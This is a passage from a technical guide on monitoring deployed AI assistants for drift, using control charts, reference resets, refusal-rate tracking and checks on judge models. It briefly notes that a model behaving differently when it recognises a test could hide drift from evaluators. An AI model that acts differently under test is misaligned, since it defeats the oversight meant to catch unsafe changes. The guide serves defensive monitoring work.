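The result also depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. Kaplan mostly used the version fine-tuned on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. But with reasoning off, fine-tuning on correct advice had itself lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points and Llama's by 19. A comparison with that version leaves out this drop. A company that wants to know whether its fine-tuned model is still as safe as the original has to compare it with the original.

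The method has blind spots that more questions of the same kind would not remove:

- It can't detect changes in dispositions that no question covers, or changes that the judge doesn't recognise. The judge's other errors largely cancel out, as long as the same judge grades both versions.
- A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could hide drift. Two judges rated the questions six out of seven for looking like a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but Kaplan did not test a model that hides drift deliberately.
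- An overall score can miss drift in one disposition. In a preliminary run with seven dispositions, the overall share of aligned answers fell by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points, while the share on self-interest fell by about 18.

When a model gets a series of small updates, each version can be compared with the original or with the version before it, which is the same choice between a fixed and a moving reference as in a control chart. Suppose that, with reasoning on, each update lowers Qwen's aligned share by one point. Comparing a version with the one before it has about a 14% chance of detecting the change. After five updates, comparing the latest version with the original has a 99% chance of detecting the total drop of five points.

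The original model may no longer be available by then, especially if a provider hosts it. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so a team can grade old and new replies with the same judge. But stored replies don't fully replace the old model, because readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to three points between servers, as much as the smallest drift the method can reliably detect.

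## When should the reference be frozen, reset or allowed to learn?

Freezing the reference suits a team that has plenty of clean data and fears a slow decline, while letting it learn suits a team that has just launched and has very little data. Most teams are somewhere in between, and the conditions below can favor different choices for the same team.

| Condition | What it favours |
|---|---|
| About 50 reference points or fewer, probably clean | Learning behind a gate, then freezing |
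| 500 or more clean points | Freezing |
| Reference possibly contaminated | Rebuilding it with robust estimates first |
| Normal behaviour moves in occasional steps with known dates | Freezing, with a reset after each step |
| Normal behaviour moves all the time | A rolling baseline, plus a fixed test with known right answers |
| The team fears a sudden large jump | Either, so a rolling baseline is enough |
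| The team fears a small or slow change | Freezing, with a CUSUM or EWMA chart |
| The team can trace alarms to their causes | Learning is fairly safe |
| The team cannot trace them | Freezing |
| A missed fault costs more than a false alarm | Freezing, with the usual limits |
| A false alarm costs more | Freezing, with a tolerated range |

A new assistant on a hosted model often has only 30 days of data, which is a reason to let the reference learn, but it also often raises alarms that nobody can trace, which is a reason to freeze it. A reasonable compromise is to let the reference learn behind a gate for the first few months, test the accumulated data for a trend, and then freeze it. If false alarms are the main problem, a tolerated range works better than a short rolling window, which soon suppresses alarms for real faults too.

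### Criteria for recalculating limits

Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, passes on four questions that Perry Regier of Dow Chemical asked before revising a chart. Advantive, a software maker, asks a similar set and adds one about the amount of data. Together they give five conditions:

1. The process really behaves differently from before. If it doesn't, the old limits still apply.
2. The team knows why. If it doesn't, it should look for the cause and leave the limits alone.
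3. The new behaviour is acceptable. If it isn't, the team should remove the cause.
4. The team expects the new behaviour to last.
5. Enough data have arrived since the change to estimate new limits.

Practitioners disagree about the third condition. The flow chart in NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) applies the same tests to improvement and deterioration: whether the change is significant, has a real cause and has lasted. iSixSigma, a website for quality practitioners, would keep the old limits after a deterioration that the team can repair, and recalculate them after one that it can't.

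The second case is common with hosted models, because a customer can't undo a provider's update. Recalculating the reference then makes sense, since a chart that is always in alarm can't show a new fault. But the team should record the change as a defect it can't fix, so that nobody later mistakes the new reference for a standard of good behaviour.

NHS England and NHS Improvement use dice to show what happens when people reset limits too late or too early. They rolled an ordinary die 15 times, then 12 more times with 20 added to each score, to imitate a treatment that helps more patients. For the last three scores, they rolled a die with only the faces 4, 5 and 6 and added 10. An analyst who keeps the original limits, centred near 3.5, sees only improvement, even though the last three scores are far below the 12 before them. An analyst who resets the limits after four improved scores gets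 three false signals in the following weeks, even though the die and the added 20 stay the same.

### How much new data, and the case for routine updating

Recommendations vary widely on how much data is needed to set limits. Wheeler considers limits temporary if they are based on fewer than 15 to 20 values, and sees little point in revising them after about 50. Dudley and Michelson (2026), writing for users of JMP software, recommend about 30 samples in *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now*. BPI Consulting's *How Much Data Do I Need to Calculate Control Limits* (2016) revisits the firm's earlier advice to recalculate the limits with each new point from the fifth onward, lock them at 20 points and recalculate them at 100. Nordtest's *Handbook of Internal Quality Control* (2026), written for chemical laboratories, accepts preliminary limits from about 25 values but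 recommends at least 60, spread over a year, before a laboratory fixes them.

An estimate of sigma from fifty values is still typically off by 10%, and an estimate 10% too low more than doubles the false-alarm rate. Wheeler's cut-off is therefore too early for a team that needs a predictable number of alarms, though it may suit a team that mainly wants to start investigating.

The length of the reference period matters as well as the number of points. Nordtest warns that a short period usually gives too small a standard deviation because it leaves out slower sources of variation. The assistant's team could run its 1,000 prompts 30 times in one afternoon, but that would show only how much the refusal rate varies within an afternoon. Waiting a full year is hardly practical either, because a provider may replace a model several times in that period. Nordtest's advice concerns control samples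 that stay the same for years.

The case for routine updating is strongest when a chart starts with very little data. In simulations by Huberts and colleagues, charts built on five samples had large initial errors. Updating with new in-control data corrected these errors, which a fixed reference would have kept.

Dudley and Michelson argue that a chart that keeps recalculating its limits can miss a 1.5-sigma shift indefinitely, while fixed limits reveal it within about five samples. Both claims exaggerate the difference. A three-sigma limit alone needs 15 points on average to detect such a shift, and only a CUSUM chart detects it in about five. If sigma is known, an expanding baseline with 100 stable points has about an 85% chance of raising an alarm within 50 points. Their warning applies much better to short rolling windows and expanding baselines with few points.

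The two sides disagree mainly about how soon to freeze the limits. Dudley and Michelson also let the limits change during Phase I, and iSixSigma allows automatic recalculation while a team is still developing its limits. Huberts, Goedhart and Does say that the main reason to update during monitoring is a shortage of reliable Phase I data, and they would usually stop updating with 500 points. For a hosted model with untraceable alarms, the evidence favours freezing early.

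Some laboratories update their control limits on a schedule and use a statistical test to choose which data to include. *SOP 22 — Control charts* (2007), a procedure for measuring carbon dioxide in seawater, has the laboratory wait until there are at least as many new results as original ones, then compare the two means with a t-test. If the means don't differ significantly, the laboratory may pool all the data; otherwise it uses only the new data. The laboratory also compares the standard deviations with an F-test. NIST's *SOP 30 Process Measurement Assurance* (2019) uses the same two tests for setting new limits.

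For the assistant, whose refusal rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, whether the t-test detects the drift depends on the length of the periods compared. Two successive 30-day means differ by 0.3 points, or 1.7 standard errors, so the test has about a 60% chance of missing the drift. Two 100-day means differ by a full point, about ten standard errors. But a significant result shows only that the rate has changed, and a team that automatically switched to the new data would include the fault in its reference.

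### Resetting after a model update

When a provider announces an update, the team can prepare for the reset:

1. Before the update, run the fixed prompts on the old model several more times and store every answer.
2. Mark the date and the new version on the chart. NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend such notes as a "memory of changes", and Nordtest wants laboratories to log new reagents, new control solutions and instrument problems for the same reason.
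3. Read the answers that changed. If the refusal rate rose by two points, at least 20 of the 1,000 prompts have new refusals, few enough for one person to check in an hour.
4. Collect data from the new model on separate days, and test them for a trend.
5. Estimate the new reference. Record its value, the old value, the dates of the data, the reason for accepting the change and the name of the person who approved it.
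6. Keep the old reference and its stored answers.

If the team knows the size of the effect in advance, it can reset sooner. In Dudley and Michelson's example, a factory speeds up a process and expects 5% less moisture in the product. It can move the centre line and limits by that amount at once, then check whether the new data agree. Wheeler allows a team to combine a new mean with the old estimate of spread if it expects only the mean to change. A customer seldom knows how a provider's update will affect refusals, so it usually has to collect new data.

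The sixth step protects against a series of resets that each look harmless. If the team accepts a rise of 0.7 percentage points five times, the refusal rate goes from 5% to 8.5%. Each reset may have a sensible reason on record, but no one has approved the total rise. The team should therefore also chart the total change since the *first* reference, and continue that chart through every reset. At launch, the team should agree how large the total change may become before someone more senior reviews the whole history.

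### One fixed and one rolling reference

A team can run both kinds of reference at once. A CUSUM with a fixed reference detects changes that accumulate, and a Shewhart chart with a 30-day rolling baseline detects jumps. After a harmless shift, the CUSUM raises alarms every few days until the team resets its reference, but the rolling chart keeps working.

Running two charts produces more false alarms. At three sigma, each has the false-alarm probability of 0.0027 that NIST gives for a normal distribution. If the charts were independent, the chance that at least one raised a false alarm on a given day would be

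$$1-(1-0.0027)^2 = 0.0054,$$

so the combined ARL would be about 185 instead of 370. To restore 370, each chart may have a false-alarm probability of only

$$1-\sqrt{1-0.0027} = 0.00135,$$

which puts three-sigma limits at about 3.2 sigma. Each chart alone then has an ARL of 740. For a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$, that means raising $h$ from 4.77 to about 5.45, by Siegmund's approximation. Its average delay for a one-sigma shift grows from ten days to 11, a small price for the second chart.

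The charts are not independent, because an unusually high day pushes both upwards. Some of their false alarms coincide, so the true combined ARL is somewhat above 370. The rolling chart's limits should be slightly wider, at 3.26 sigma, because the mean of 30 days has its own chance error, which makes the gap between a new point and the baseline vary by 1.7% more than the point itself. This assumes that the team takes sigma from the count formula or a long stable period and doesn't re-estimate it from the window.

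Monitoring more metrics produces more false alarms. Nordtest calculates that charting 20 substances at once raises the share of runs with a false alarm from 0.54% to 10.3%, and advises wider limits for the less important substances. A team with two charts for each of 50 metrics would get about one false alarm a week with limits at 3.2 sigma, the same as with one chart per metric at three sigma. To get only one a year, it would have to set all the limits at about 4.2 sigma.

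### An update followed by a slow drift

Suppose the assistant has run for 100 days at a refusal rate of 5%, and the provider announces an update for day 101. The rate jumps to 7%. The team reads the new refusals, finds that the customer wants them, and uses days 101 to 130 as its second reference. From day 201, the rate rises by 0.01 points a day for an unknown reason. At launch, the team agreed that a total change of three points would require a full review.

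The table gives the expected gaps in percentage points, without daily noise.

| Day | True rate | Gap to rolling baseline | Gap to current fixed reference | Total change since first reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, before the update | 5.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101, first day of the new model | 7.0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 131, after the reset | 7.0% | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 255, during the drift | 7.55% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 2.55 |
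| 300, during the drift | 8.0% | 0.16 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the provider had not announced the update, both charts would probably have detected it within a week. The rolling chart has about an 85% chance of raising an alarm in the first five days, and the CUSUM takes about three days on average. Without a reset, the CUSUM would then raise another alarm every three days, and the later drift would go unnoticed among them.

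The rolling chart is almost useless against the drift, because its daily chance of an alarm rises only from one in 740 to about one in 620. The CUSUM with the second reference detects the drift after roughly 55 days, around day 255, when the rate is about 7.55%.

The team should not reset at this point, because it doesn't know the cause. Suppose it resets anyway, taking another 30 days of data as its third reference. The CUSUM starts again from zero, and with each further alarm and reset the team accepts roughly another 0.7 points of change. The chart of total change is unaffected. If the team plots a 30-day average on it, which lags the true rate by about two weeks, the plotted total reaches three points around day 315 and triggers the review.

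### When the judge changes

The team also charts the mean grade that a judge model gives the assistant's answers. A fall in this grade could mean that the assistant has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. To tell which, the team needs a second anchor set of stored answers that never change, which the current judge regrades at intervals. Fixed prompts can't separate the two causes, because the assistant writes new answers to them every day.

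Calibration laboratories do something similar when they routinely measure a *check standard*, an object with a stable value. NIST's *Control Charts for Calibration of Mass Standards* (2019) includes one in the weighing process, and its *SOP 30* calls for a first measurement right after the laboratory calibrates its standards or services an instrument. The equivalent time for the assistant's team is right after any change of judge or grading prompt.

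Comparing the two anchor sets with live traffic narrows down the cause:

| Stored answers | New answers to fixed prompts | Live traffic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Grades fall | Users ask different things |
| Steady | Grades fall | Grades fall | The assistant has changed |
| Grades fall | Grades fall | Grades fall | The judge has changed, and perhaps the assistant too |

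Suppose the mean grade for the fixed prompts falls from 0.80 to 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the grades of the stored answers also fall by 0.04, the whole drop is due to a change in the judge. If they fall by only 0.01, about 0.03 of the drop is due to the assistant. This subtraction assumes that the judge changed equally for old and new answers. That assumption may fail if the assistant's style has changed, so the team should add recent answers to the stored set from time to time and keep the old ones.

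*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this comparison into an automatic rule. People grade the stored answers once, before monitoring begins. At regular intervals the current judge grades a randomly chosen stored answer, and the monitor records the gap between that grade and the human one. It then bets imaginary money that the average gap has moved, as the conformal monitors described earlier bet on p-values. With one grading criterion and a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, it signals that the judge has changed when a stake has grown 40-fold. A separate monitor tracks the grades of live answers.

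If only one monitor raises an alarm, the rule attributes the problem to whatever that monitor watches. If both do, it attributes the problem to the judge, provided that the alarm on the stored answers comes first or follows within a set number of items, called the *guard window*. With a window of 300 items and a stored answer after every tenth, the team has 30 more stored answers on which to detect a problem with the judge. With too few stored answers, the window could close before the problem is detected, and the team might then roll back a healthy assistant.

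Li tested the rule on two real changes to the judge. The monitor detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the monitored system. A stricter grading prompt was harder to attribute because it also set off the monitor on live answers. With a guard window of 300, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. On a second data set of text summaries, the stricter prompt shifted the grades more, and the rule was correct in all 240 runs.

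A common alternative is to repeat a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every new grade. On the same stored answers, this raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams. A Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, kept false alarms within the chosen limit but detected the switch between Gemini models only 8% of the time. The shift was small, between 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a team needs a sensitive test as well as a fixed set of answers.

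If the assistant and the judge change at about the same time, the rule identifies the judge as the cause, and a real fault in the assistant can go unnoticed. This could easily happen when both models come from one provider. When the rule points to the judge, the team should have people grade a sample of recent answers, or use an unchanged judge to grade old and new answers.

If the team itself decides to replace the judge, it can avoid most of this uncertainty by running both judges on the same answers for a few weeks, much as a laboratory tests the same patients' samples with two lots of reagent. The average difference between the judges' grades shows how far to move the reference for those grades. The team still needs human grades, because both judges can make the same error. Nordtest similarly warns laboratories that if they use one stock solution both to calibrate an instrument and to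 check it, an error in the solution will not show up.
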